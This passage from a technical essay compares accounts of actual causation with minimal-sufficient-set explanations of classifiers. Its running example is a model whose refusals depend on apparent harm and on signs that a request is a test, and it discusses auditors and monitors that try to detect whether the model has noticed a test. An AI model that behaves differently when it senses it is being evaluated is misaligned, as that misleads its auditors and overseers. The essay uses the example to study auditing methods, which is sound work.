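- AC3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise it is a but-for test with some facts held fixed as they actually were. Halpern motivates this by noting that people blame Suzy for the broken bottle because her rock hit it and Billy's did not.

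First, suppose that the rocks hit together. If we set ST to 0, Billy's rock still shatters the bottle. It also shatters if we hold other variables fixed, because they are all 1. So Suzy's throw does not meet AC2 by itself, and neither does Billy's. If we set both ST and BT to 0, the bottle stays intact, so the pair of throws is the cause and each throw is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under this definition.

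If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's rock doesn't hit, so BH is actually 0 and we can include it in W. When we set ST to 0 and hold BH at 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause by itself. Billy's throw isn't a cause by itself, because Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle when we set BT to 0, whatever other variables we hold at their actual values. His throw isn't part of a larger cause either. To save the bottle, we would have to change Suzy's throw or her hit, and each of those is already a cause alone, so AC3 rules out any larger set that includes Billy's throw.

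Researchers still use the example to check new methods. An algorithm in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds that no single event passes the but-for test and that two events are actual causes, Suzy's throw and her hit. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) use the modified definition as one part of another notion, "sufficient cause".

The 2005 definition gives a different answer when the rocks hit together, because it lets us set other variables to values they did not actually have. If Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is his. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) reaches the same verdict about two arsonists when either one's match would have burned down the forest.

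Without a restriction on this freedom, Billy's late throw would also count as a cause, because we could suppose that Suzy did not throw. The 2005 definition therefore requires that the outcome still occur when the candidate cause keeps its actual value and we return any of the other variables to theirs. Billy's throw does not meet this requirement. If Billy throws, Suzy does not, and we return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle does not shatter.

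Halpern and Pearl had to tighten this restriction once before. In a story by Hopkins and Pearl, one man loads a gun that nobody fires, and a shot from another gun kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death. The modified definition avoids this result because it excludes worlds in which someone fires the unused gun.

The choice between "cause" and "part of a cause" is partly a matter of terminology, since Halpern proves that every part of a cause under his 2015 definition is a cause under the two earlier ones. But he also sees an advantage in keeping the terms apart. Suppose lightning strikes, someone drops a match, and a forest burns. Under the 2015 definition, each event is a cause by itself if the fire needed both, but only the pair is a cause if either was enough. Under the 2005 definition, each is a cause in both situations.

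### Beckers's return to sufficient sets

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) argues that this line of work lost sight of its original aim. In a 2000 book, Pearl defended his first definition by claiming that causal models could make the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set precise, and that his definition gave intuitive answers in difficult cases. According to Beckers, later authors kept only the appeal to cases. Each revision handles some counterexamples, but then someone finds others. Beckers thinks this process can't settle the matter, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them.

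His more specific complaint about the 2001 and 2005 definitions concerns a clause that Halpern describes as a sufficiency condition. The set in that clause can include things that never happened, such as Billy not throwing, so it need not be a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome.

Beckers proves that the 2015 definition fits the sufficient-set pattern, but only with a very weak notion of sufficiency. A set of events counts as sufficient if the outcome occurs when we hold those events at their actual values in the actual circumstances. Every set of actual events meets this condition, even the empty one, because the outcome did occur. So only the necessity half of the definition can rule out a candidate cause.

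His repair is to require sufficiency along a causal network. An event is directly sufficient for another if it produces it whatever values we give to all the other variables. A set is sufficient for an outcome along a network if a series of directly sufficient steps leads from the set to the outcome. X = x is then a cause of the outcome if both happened and there are a set W of actual events and a network N such that

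- X = x together with W is sufficient for the outcome along N
- for some other value x′, X = x′ together with W is not sufficient for the outcome along N or any part of N.

As in AC3, X must also be minimal.

Suzy's throw passes the test in both stories. Her throw is directly sufficient for her rock to hit, and the hit is directly sufficient for the bottle to break, whatever Billy's rock does. If she does not throw, there is no such route through her rock. When the rocks hit together, Billy's throw passes in the same way, so each throw is a cause by itself.

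When Billy's rock is late, the route fails at a middle step, because his throw leads to a hit only if Suzy's rock has missed, and it did not miss. We could add Suzy's hit to W, but her hit is enough without Billy's throw. Beckers also tests a definition in which a set only has to guarantee the outcome, by any route. Under that definition, Billy's late throw is a cause, just as it is under the simple NESS test.

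A story by Rosenberg and Glymour shows where Beckers and Halpern disagree. A gang leader orders an obedient member to join him in a murder. Both shoot at the same time, and either shot would have killed the victim. If the leader had not acted, the member would not have either, so the leader's action passes the but-for test. The member's shot doesn't, because the leader would still have fired. The two actions together are not a cause either, because the leader's action meets AC2 by itself. So under the 2015 definition the member's shot is not even part of a cause, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. Beckers's definition counts both actions as causes, because the member's shot was directly sufficient for the death. The 2015 definition treats two overdetermining events alike in the bottle story, but not when one of them brings about the other.

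Beckers also relies on examples in the end. He chooses among twelve possible definitions by comparing their results on these examples with intuitions, mostly those of Halpern and Pearl themselves. His definition matches the intuitions well, but he says this kind of evidence cannot settle the matter by itself.

### Where the accounts agree and disagree

| Account | Rocks hit together | Suzy's rock hits first |
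|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither throw is a cause | neither throw is a cause |
| Simple NESS test | each throw is a cause | each throw is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | each throw is a cause | only Suzy's throw |
| Halpern, 2015 | the pair is the cause, each throw is part of it | only Suzy's throw |
| Beckers | each throw is a cause | only Suzy's throw |

Nearly everyone accepts the verdict in the last three rows of the right-hand column and thinks an account needs repair if it does not imply that verdict. Philosophers also widely agree that the two throws have equal standing when the rocks hit together, and most recent accounts count each throw as a cause or part of one. Most philosophers accept that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause, though something can be a cause without passing it. Some make an exception for omissions and for events that merely prevent something.

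Unequal contributions are more controversial. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case where Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count Jane's dose as a cause of Bob's death. The NESS test and the 2015 definition do not, since Julie's dose was enough and Jane's was not. But if Julie's only options in the model are a full dose or half a dose, the 2015 definition makes Jane's dose part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the role of Jane's dose should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

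Two cases can also share the same equations but seem to call for different verdicts. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison it. Either the antidote or the lack of poison was enough for the man to survive, just as either rock was enough to break the bottle. Yet most people deny that the antidote caused his survival. Halpern concludes that causation depends on more than the equations, and adds a ranking of how normal different situations are. A world where the assassin uses poison and the bodyguard adds no antidote could be used to show that the antidote was a cause only if it were at least as normal as the actual world, which it isn't.

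Andreas and Günther question the practice of holding facts fixed. A boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. Suppose we hold fixed that the boulder is rolling towards her, but imagine that it never came loose. She would not have ducked, and it would have hit her, so the boulder's coming loose counts as a cause of her escape. This seems absurd, partly because a boulder that never came loose could not be rolling. But in the bottle story we also imagine something impossible under the equations, that Suzy does not throw and Billy's accurate rock still does not hit. Andreas and Günther think defenders of the method need to explain why only one of these is allowed. Halpern concedes that all three Halpern-Pearl definitions fail in a similar story unless he also uses normality.

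The choice of variables can also change which throws count as causes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that a model with only ST, BT and BS treats the two throws alike, so it cannot distinguish rocks that hit together from Suzy's rock hitting first. Adding SH and BH fixes this. The first part of *Causes and Explanations* suggests instead giving BS three values: 0 if the bottle survives, 1 if Suzy's rock shatters it and 2 if Billy's does. Without Suzy's throw, the value would have been 2 instead of 1, so her throw passes even the but-for test. However, this approach builds the answer into the description of the outcome.

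In a more troubling example from Halpern, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so his definition counts the pair as the cause. Now add a variable that is 1 only if the match falls without lightning, and let the forest burn if lightning strikes or this variable is 1. In the new model, only the lightning is a cause, and the match is not even part of one. The equations now have the same form as those for Suzy's early rock, although nothing about the fire has changed. Halpern defends the result by arguing that a modeller who adds only that variable is interested only in whether the fire was due to the lightning.

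In the bottle story, at least, a camera could show whose rock hit first, so we have a reason to include SH and BH in the model that doesn't depend on our interests. Other cases may offer no such record. Hitchcock calls the choice of an appropriate model "more a matter of art than science". He also suspects that people's judgments about causes come from several considerations that favor different answers, rather than from a single coherent concept.

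## Where minimal sufficient sets match actual causes and where they do not

To test an explainer's output against a theory of causation, we need a causal model of the classifier. Researchers usually choose a simple one, with a variable for each input feature, a variable for the output, and no variables in between. In this model, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it is part of some actual cause. This match can fail when features affect one another, or when one signal inside the network can switch off another.

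### The one-step model of a classifier

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, build a causal model of an image classifier. Each input variable records whether a pixel is visible or masked, and the output is 1 if the classifier gives the same answer as for the full image. The causal model treats the whole network as one equation, so the inputs affect the output in a single step.

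The model also assumes that the inputs are causally independent, so that changing one does not change another. According to Chockler and colleagues, every tool that explains a classifier without using its internals makes this assumption in practice. They argue that it is accurate for images, because pasting a colored patch over part of a photo leaves the pixels outside the patch unchanged. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated because photos show real objects, but changing one pixel does not cause the next to change. They accept that the assumption may fail for concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name and then use them to classify the input.

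The argument also applies to single words in a prompt, but it applies less well to apparent harm (A) and signs of testing (D), because each is a pattern across many words and the same words may contribute to both.

### When sufficiency implies a cause

Chockler and Halpern compare this kind of explanation with Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause. A context here is a set of background circumstances that fixes the values of the inputs. X = x is a sufficient cause of an outcome if it meets four conditions:

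- SC1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- SC2. At least one member of X = x is part of an actual cause of the outcome.
- SC3. Setting X to x produces the outcome in every context.
- SC4. X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets SC1, SC2 and SC3.

Only SC2 mentions actual causes. If we drop it and apply the other three to a one-step model, we get the definition of a minimal sufficient set under the strict rule, where the remaining features may take any values. So we can ask whether a set could be sufficient and minimal although none of its members helped to cause the outcome. Theorem 1 in Chockler and Halpern rules this out under five conditions:

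- (a) The features are causally independent.
- (b) Every combination of feature values occurs in some context.
- (c) The features include everything that feeds directly into the output.
- (d) Some combination of feature values would have prevented the outcome.
- (e) The explanation contains only these features.

To prove this, take a combination that would have prevented the outcome and differs from the actual input in as few features as possible. At least one of the features that differ must be in X, because SC3 guarantees the outcome whenever all of X keeps its actual values. Changing all the features that differ prevents the outcome, but changing only some of them does not, so together they are an actual cause. X therefore contains part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

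In the running example, the model refuses for every combination except the one with neither A nor D. The actual cause is therefore the pair {A, D}, and the explanation {A} contains only part of it.

### Each collection determines the other

Theorem 1 guarantees only that one member of a minimal sufficient set is part of an actual cause. A stronger result covers every member.

In a one-step model with independent features, the actual causes under Halpern's 2015 definition are the minimal change sets, also known as contrastive explanations. A set of features is a minimal change set if changing it can flip the output but changing any smaller part of it cannot. Halpern's definition also lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change the candidate cause, but that makes no difference here because the features we leave alone keep their actual values anyway.

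A set S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every minimal change set. If S shares no feature with one of these sets, we can flip the output by changing that set while keeping S fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to the features outside S flips the output. The changed features include a minimal change set, which shares no feature with S.

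A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* by translating both kinds of explanation into logic and then applying a result about diagnosing faulty systems that Reiter had published in the 1980s. The table shows this relationship for three models, including the scoring model used earlier to compare replacement rules.

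| Model and input | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses if A or D; both present | {A}, {D} | {A, D} |
| Refuses only if A and D; both present | {A, D} | {A}, {D} |
| "Yes" if 3a + 2b − 2c is at least 2; a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |

It follows that a feature is in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it is in some minimal change set, which is Proposition 6 in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). Suppose a minimal change set C contains feature i. Fixing i and everything outside C gives a sufficient set, because every other minimal change set has a member outside C. Any minimal sufficient subset of this set must still share a feature with C, and i is the only feature of C available, so the subset contains i. The same construction with the roles exchanged proves the other direction.

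In one-step models, each feature in the explanation is part of an actual cause of the output being explained. This better supports the claim that the model used those features than the argument from the definition alone, which showed only that each feature makes a difference on some input, perhaps not the one being explained.

A single explanation does not support the negative claim that the model used nothing else. If D is in no minimal sufficient set, it is not part of any actual cause. But an auditor who has only {A} cannot tell whether D is in another set, and in the running example it is.

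Even experts can miss a minimal sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues use a toy decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips long texts, reads short texts that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short text by a known author in a new thread, the tree predicts "read". They give {short, new thread}, the path this text takes through the tree, as the only minimal sufficient set. But {short, known author} is also sufficient, because the user reads short texts by known authors whether or not the thread is new. Their own theorem yields this second set. The minimal change sets are {length} and {thread, author}, and a minimal sufficient set must include at least one feature from each, so length can be paired with either thread or author.

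### What the match depends on

For minimal sufficient sets to match actual causes, the explainer has to consider the same alternatives as the causal model. In the scoring example, c = 0 is part of an actual cause, since the output flips if a changes to 0 and c changes to 1. Masking with 0 never sets c to 1, so it gives only {a} and {b}, which wrongly suggests that c played no part.

Chockler and colleagues also prove a match for masking, but there the effect is the label of a fully masked image, which differs from the original image's label. A set of pixels is a minimal sufficient set exactly when masking those pixels is an actual cause of the masked image's label. In the running example, the model answers a request with neither feature, and adding A alone would make it refuse, so the absence of A is an actual cause of that answer. It does not follow that A alone caused the model to refuse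 the auditor's request, since D would have produced that refusal anyway.

Whether minimal sufficient sets match actual causes also depends on the definition of actual causation. Beckers discusses a case in which a major and a sergeant both order a corporal to charge, and the corporal obeys the major unless the major is silent. The only minimal sufficient set is the major's order. The sergeant's order is not sufficient, because the major might call a halt. It is also not a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition or Beckers's own, but it is a cause under the 2005 definition, which lets us suppose that the major was silent. Beckers (2022) proves in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that when inputs are independent, something is a cause in his sense if and only if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation.

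Where the two approaches agree, both may still conflict with common sense. In another example that Beckers takes from Halpern, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up, under these rules:

- If the first two voters agree, their choice wins.
- If the last four agree and the first disagrees, the first voter's choice wins.
- Otherwise the majority wins.

In an example with five voters, the first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, and under the voting rule they go. The first two votes are a minimal sufficient set. The first vote and the three votes to stay are another, because the first voter's choice would still have won if the second voter had also chosen to stay. All five votes are therefore parts of actual causes under the 2015 definition, including the three against the outcome. Halpern thinks that only the first two should count. Beckers writes that his definition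 counts only those two, but the set of four votes also meets his conditions. A minimal sufficient set can thus include inputs that weigh against the output, so it is not always a list of reasons in the output's favor.

### Features that affect one another

Chockler and Halpern give an example that shows why Theorem 1 needs independence. They use the equations A = B and C = A or (not A and B), in a context where all three variables are 1. The second equation is equivalent to C = A or B. If we write D for B and Y for C, this is the running example with the added equation A = D. That equation could hold if testers write their requests to look harmful, so that a request looks harmful only because it is a test.

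The set {A} meets SC1, SC3 and SC4, because setting A to 1 guarantees a refusal and nothing smaller does. Setting D to 0 also makes A 0, and the model answers, so D is an actual cause by itself. If we set only A to 0, D is still 1 and the model still refuses, so A alone is not an actual cause. The pair {A, D} is not one either, because changing D alone prevents the refusal. A is therefore not part of any actual cause, so SC2 fails even though an auditor who receives {A} has a minimal sufficient set.

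On Beckers's definition, however, A is also a cause of the refusal, so the explanation {A} is not wrong. The equations are the same as in the story of the gang leader and the obedient member, with D as the leader and A as the member, and Beckers counts both actions as causes there.

The right model also depends on which system the auditor is asking about. The link from D to A comes from how testers write requests, not from the network. An auditor can edit a request so that it no longer looks harmful but still looks like a test, and the network will process it like any other request. The one-step model correctly describes what the network does with these requests, but it is the wrong model for asking what would have happened if the request had not been a test.

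Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, measured how much such links can change the answer. Their program takes a trained network and a set of equations for how its yes-or-no inputs affect one another, and finds every actual cause of a prediction under the 2015 definition. It works through candidate sets from the smallest up:

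- The program flips the values of the candidate set. Each other input may either follow its equation or stay at its actual value.
- It does not try these combinations one by one. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's output for a whole group of them.
- If the bounds show that no combination in the group changes the prediction, the program discards the group. If they show that every combination does, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the program splits the group in two and repeats the step.

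The program finished every test with up to 28 inputs within a limit of three minutes per case. Checking the combinations one at a time worked only up to 20 inputs.

In one example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant has high expenses and unsecured exposure but not a high income. If the inputs are independent, the pairs {income, expenses}, {income, exposure} and {expenses, exposure} are both the actual causes and the minimal sufficient sets. If equations link the inputs, income is a cause by itself, because changing it also changes expenses. An explainer that assumes independence could therefore return {expenses, exposure} and leave out income, the one feature that would have been enough to change the rating.

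Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households in SNAP, the main food-assistance program in the United States, to check whether officials decided their benefits correctly. Ten of the network's 20 inputs follow from the others under federal rules. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from the separate inputs for elderly and disabled members. The network selected households with 11 different profiles. The computer program found a median of 23 causes per profile when it applied the rules and 50 when it treated the inputs as independent.

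The researchers then took all 1,118 causes from the independent version and recalculated the ten derived inputs for each.

| Result once the rules apply | Share of the 1,118 causes |
|---|---|
| No longer changes the prediction (spurious) | 14.9% |
| Exactly matches a true cause | 14.8% |
| Changes the prediction but includes more than is needed | 70.3% |

A spurious cause might depend on a household that has an elderly member but does not count as having an elderly or disabled member. In randomly generated test problems, 5.0% of the causes were spurious, and 74.3% worked but included more than needed. The independent version also found only a third of the true minimal causes in those problems.

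The 14.9% is a share of change sets, so it does not measure how often a minimal sufficient set would include the wrong feature. It also comes from only 11 profiles, a simplified version of the rules, and a network with 62.8% accuracy, when always giving the more common answer would have achieved 60.3%. Strobel and colleagues warn that a fuller set of rules or a better network could give a different figure. The oversized causes may be a bigger problem for auditors than the spurious ones. A feature that is a cause by itself must be in every sufficient set, but an explainer that wrongly treats it as half of a pair can return a set without it.

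### Two networks with the same behavior

Even if A and D are independent, minimal sufficient sets can fail to match actual causes because of what happens inside the network. Two small networks illustrate this. Both take A and D as inputs, have one internal signal for apparent harm (H_A) and another for signs of testing (H_D), and refuse when their output Y is 1. In the symmetric network, each signal copies its input. In the switching network, the harm signal can turn off the testing signal.

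| | Symmetric network | Switching network |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal | H_A = A | H_A = A |
| Testing signal | H_D = D | H_D = the smaller of D and 1 − H_A |
| Output | Y = H_A + H_D, but at most 1 | Y = H_A + H_D, but at most 1 |
| Values when A = 1 and D = 1 | H_A = 1, H_D = 1, Y = 1 | H_A = 1, H_D = 0, Y = 1 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A}, {D} | {A}, {D} |
| Actual cause among the inputs | A and D together | A alone |
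| Set A to 0 and hold H_D at its actual value | still refuses | answers |

Both networks compute "A or D". Their outputs are equal even if A and D take values between 0 and 1, because adding A to the smaller of D and 1 − A always gives the smaller of A + D and 1. Minimal sufficient sets depend only on the outputs, so both networks have the same ones.

The actual causes differ. For yes-or-no inputs, the switching network has the same equations as the story in which Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, with A as Suzy's throw and D as Billy's. As in that story, A is a cause by itself and D is not part of any cause under the 2015 definition, the 2005 definition or Beckers's. An explainer that returns {D} for the switching network names a feature that is sufficient for the refusal but did not cause it.

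No method that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish these networks, even with more queries or a better search. Masking features, proving that a set is sufficient and listing every minimal sufficient set all produce the same data for both networks. Any such method must therefore give the same answer for both about whether D helped to cause the refusal, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

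This is consistent with Theorem 1, because condition (c) requires the features to feed directly into the output, and in these networks the internal signals H_A and H_D do that instead. We can meet the condition by leaving H_A and H_D out of the causal model, but then it no longer includes the difference between the networks.

An auditor who can look inside the network can run the test in the last row of the table, but needs a reason to think that H_D is the component that carries the signs of testing. Real networks seldom have a single component that controls a behavior so cleanly, especially if other components can take over its role.

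A feature can also be an actual cause without belonging to any minimal sufficient set. Beckers describes an employer who hires an applicant only if neither of two people objects. One of them rejects every religious applicant, and the other rejects everyone who is not religious. Nobody is ever hired, so the decision does not depend on religion, and the only minimal sufficient set is the empty set. Yet a religious applicant is turned down because the first person objected to their religion. Religion is an actual cause under both Beckers's definition and the 2015 definition. If we hold fixed that the second person did not object and suppose that the applicant was not religious, the applicant gets the job. So even a complete list of minimal sufficient sets can miss a protected attribute that the process used.

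### The missing condition on the path

Both kinds of error arise because looking for minimal sufficient sets is a form of the simple NESS test, which counts a feature as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Under the strict rule, the features that pass this test are exactly those that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Every feature in a minimal sufficient set passes because it is necessary for that set to be sufficient. Conversely, if a feature is necessary for some larger set to be sufficient, any minimal sufficient set inside the larger one must contain that feature.

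The simple test wrongly counts Billy's late throw as a cause, and for the same reason it counts D as a cause in the switching network. Halpern found that the test lacked a definition of "sufficient". Researchers in explainable AI supply one, but their definition requires only that the output stay the same and places no condition on the path from the features to the output.

Wright's idea of sufficiency was narrower. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), he counted a set as causally sufficient for an event only if it met all the conditions of a causal law that has that event as its result. The paper expresses this by applying the test to one equation at a time. In the switching network, D can turn on H_D only if H_A is off. H_A was on, so D fails the test at the first step. In the symmetric network, D turns on H_D and H_D is enough for a refusal, so D passes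 at both steps.

### Whether the difference matters

Someone who only wants to predict a model's behavior may not care about the path that produces it. The symmetric and switching networks refuse the same requests as each other, both on a test and in deployment.

For this purpose, the actual cause of one refusal can even mislead. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that A alone caused the switching network's refusal, and concludes that signs of testing make no difference to its safety. The auditor would then miss the harmful requests that the network refuses only because they look like tests. The full list of minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {D}, would have been a better warning because it shows that D is also sufficient on its own.

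But the two networks are interchangeable only if nobody inspects or changes them. If a developer builds a monitor that reads H_D to detect whether the model has noticed a test, then on the auditor's request it gets 1 in the symmetric network and 0 in the switching network. The path also matters for questions about the past, such as which factors a lender actually considered when it turned down an applicant.

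Beckers thinks that methods that look only at the model are appropriate for explaining why it produced an output, but that people who want to act on an explanation also need to know how the things they change affect one another.

Beckers's main example is a bank that grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are enough. This is true if the applicant leaves the resulting 40,000 in savings alone. But the applicant may reasonably conclude that the savings don't matter, spend 20,000 of them, and lose the loan. Beckers therefore wants a sufficient explanation to include which variables must be left alone for it to hold. With that addition, the explanation covers the path through savings, which a minimal sufficient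 set leaves out.

Beckers also argues that something can be part of a sufficient explanation without being a good guide to action. Suppose a fire sets off the sprinklers in an office building, and the sprinklers put it out. As long as the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building will not burn down. But lighting a fire is a bad way to protect the building, because having no fire would guarantee the same result without relying on the sprinklers. Beckers counts a value as an actual cause, compared with some alternative, only if the alternative would not have given an explanation at least as good with no extra conditions. The fire therefore does not count as an actual cause of the building's survival when compared with having no fire.

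The definition is most useful when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Beckers imagines a loan applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. Either would be enough for the loan, so asking what would have happened with a lower income would not show that income mattered. But an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause in his sense, because 200,000 would not be enough without the savings. The applicant needs to know this before moving to a lower-paid job and spending the savings. A developer about to release the model from the running example is in a similar position, because the signs of testing will be gone after release.

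## When one input has many minimal sufficient sets

An auditor who receives the explanation {A} knows that apparent harm was enough for the refusal. To learn whether signs of testing (D) also played a part, the auditor would have to find out whether D appears in any of the minimal sufficient sets that the explainer did not return. One input can have an enormous number of these sets, and checking whether any of them contains D is usually much harder than finding a single set.

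### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

Huang and colleagues call a feature of an input necessary if it is in all of the input's minimal sufficient sets, relevant if it is in at least one, and irrelevant if it is in none.

One of their examples is a classifier with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if any of these rules applies, and 0 otherwise:

- features 1 and 2 are both 1
- features 1 and 4 are both 1
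- features 3 and 4 are both 1.

In the input we want to explain, feature 2 is 1 and the others are 0, so no rule applies and the output is 0. To guarantee that output, we have to block all three rules. Fixing feature 1 at 0 blocks the first two, and fixing either feature 3 or feature 4 at 0 blocks the third. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Feature 1 is necessary, features 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

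"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant for this input. Feature 2 is irrelevant because its value is 1, which can't block a rule. If its value were 0, fixing features 2 and 4 would block all three rules, so {2, 4} would be another minimal sufficient set and feature 1 would no longer be necessary.

In their other example, the model outputs 1 if at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, and ignores feature 4. When all four are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant, feature 4 is irrelevant, and no feature is necessary. Similarly, in the auditor's request, A and D are both relevant and neither is necessary.

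Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025) call features that are relevant but not necessary "facets" in *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to what would explain it. In their example, a sailor arrives for the usual Wednesday race and finds nobody there. Either calm weather or a storm would explain this, so "calm" and "storm" are facets, while "Wednesday" is necessary. They point out that rain would also be relevant if explanations did not have to be minimal, because one could add it to any explanation. Likewise, every feature of a classifier's input would be relevant without minimality, since the whole input is a sufficient set.

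In a fairness audit, it matters whether all of the minimal sufficient sets contain a protected feature or only some do. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) calls a decision biased if changing only protected features would change it. If every minimal sufficient set contains a protected feature, the decision is biased. If only some do, the decision is not biased but the classifier is, because it will make a biased decision about someone else. The paper describes one decision with five minimal sufficient sets, three of which contain a protected feature. An explainer that returned only one of the other two would not reveal the classifier's bias.

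### How fast the number of sets grows

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a proposal, a majority decides, and everyone votes yes. Any group just large enough to be a majority is a minimal sufficient set.

| Voters | Voters in each minimal set | Number of minimal sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 11 | 6 | 462 |
| 21 | 11 | 352,716 |
| 101 | 51 | about 2 × 10²⁹ |

An input with n features can have at most as many minimal sufficient sets as there are ways to choose half of those features, rounding down if n is odd. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) explains that this limit follows from Sperner's theorem, because no minimal set can contain another. The paper's example reaches the limit with a classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green, applied to an entirely green image.

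In the vote with 101 people, each explanation names 51 voters and leaves out 50 others who had the same influence. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, note that the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the size of the model. They prove that even for a decision tree, counting the sets that contain a given feature is #P-complete, so there is almost certainly no fast general method for it.

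### Why necessity is easy to check and relevance is hard

To find out whether a feature t is necessary, we can fix every other feature and ask whether the output can still change. Huang and colleagues prove that this one sufficiency check is enough:

- If the output cannot change, the features other than t are a sufficient set. We can remove features from that set until it is minimal. The result does not contain t, so t is not necessary.
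- If the output can change, the features other than t are not sufficient. No smaller set without t is sufficient either, because under the strict rule adding features never destroys sufficiency. Every minimal sufficient set must then contain t, so t is necessary.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes observe that this check changes only t. Checking a yes-or-no feature therefore takes one extra run of the model, however complicated the model is, and the check works for neural networks. It doesn't work directly for a feature with infinitely many possible values, but a decision tree compares such a feature with only a few thresholds, so testing a few values is enough. The check is the but-for test from the theory of causation, applied to one feature.

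To show that D is relevant, we have to search for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when D is removed, because every minimal sufficient set inside it must contain D. With n other features, there are 2ⁿ sets to consider. The table shows how difficult this is for several kinds of model, using results from both papers.

| Model | Deciding whether a feature is relevant |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast |
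| Monotonic classifier (raising a feature never lowers the output) | NP-hard |
| List of rules, any of which is enough for "yes" | at least as hard as anything on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Neural network, random forest or boosted trees | no harder than the second level |

Solving a problem on the second level means deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set that contains D, and the responses are all the values the other features could take. Researchers know of no fast general method for such problems, and most believe the hardest of them are harder than any problem in NP. A small neural network can compute any list of rules of this kind, so for networks with yes-or-no inputs the problem reaches the upper limit of difficulty given in the last row.

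The result for monotonic classifiers shows that the search itself is hard. Checking whether a set is sufficient takes only two runs of the model, one with all the other features at their lowest values and one with them all at their highest, but choosing which sets to check is still NP-hard. With decision trees, it is easier to determine whether some minimal set contains a given feature. Determining whether one contains a whole group of features, such as several separate signs of testing, is NP-complete even for a tree.

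For monotonic classifiers, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that tests candidate sets one at a time and uses each failed candidate to rule out others. If a candidate is not sufficient, the algorithm rules out all of its subsets. If a candidate is still sufficient without the target feature, the algorithm rules out every set that contains the candidate. In the two-out-of-three example, it needs to test only {1} and {1, 2} to show that feature 1 is relevant. To show that feature 4 is irrelevant, it has to rule out every set that contains feature 4.

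The auditor can easily check whether the model would still have refused if only the signs of testing (D) had been missing. It would have, so D is not necessary, but D may still have played a part. The auditor needs to know whether D is relevant, which is harder to determine. Finding one minimal sufficient set that contains D proves that it is relevant, while the reassuring answer, that D is irrelevant, requires showing that no minimal sufficient set contains it.

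Even a proof that D is irrelevant would cover only one request. Capdevielle and Cifuentes therefore define a property of the whole model. They call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the output on at least one input, meaning that the feature is necessary on that input. In the running example, D is useful because changing it alone changes the output on requests that look like tests but don't look harmful. To show that a feature is not useful, one has to prove that changing it alone never changes the output on any input.

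### What a collection of separate sets leaves out

The sufficient input subsets method (SIS) returns a collection of non-overlapping sets of features, and stops when the remaining features are not enough for the output. Because masking the whole collection changes the decision, Carter and colleagues infer that "the observed values responsible for this decision lie within the SIS-collection".

The two-out-of-three classifier is a counterexample. Suppose all its inputs are 1, masking sets a feature to 0, and the search finds {1, 2} first. With features 1 and 2 masked, feature 3 alone is not enough to produce the output, so the search stops. Feature 3 never appears in the collection, although it is relevant and the classifier treats it the same as the other two.

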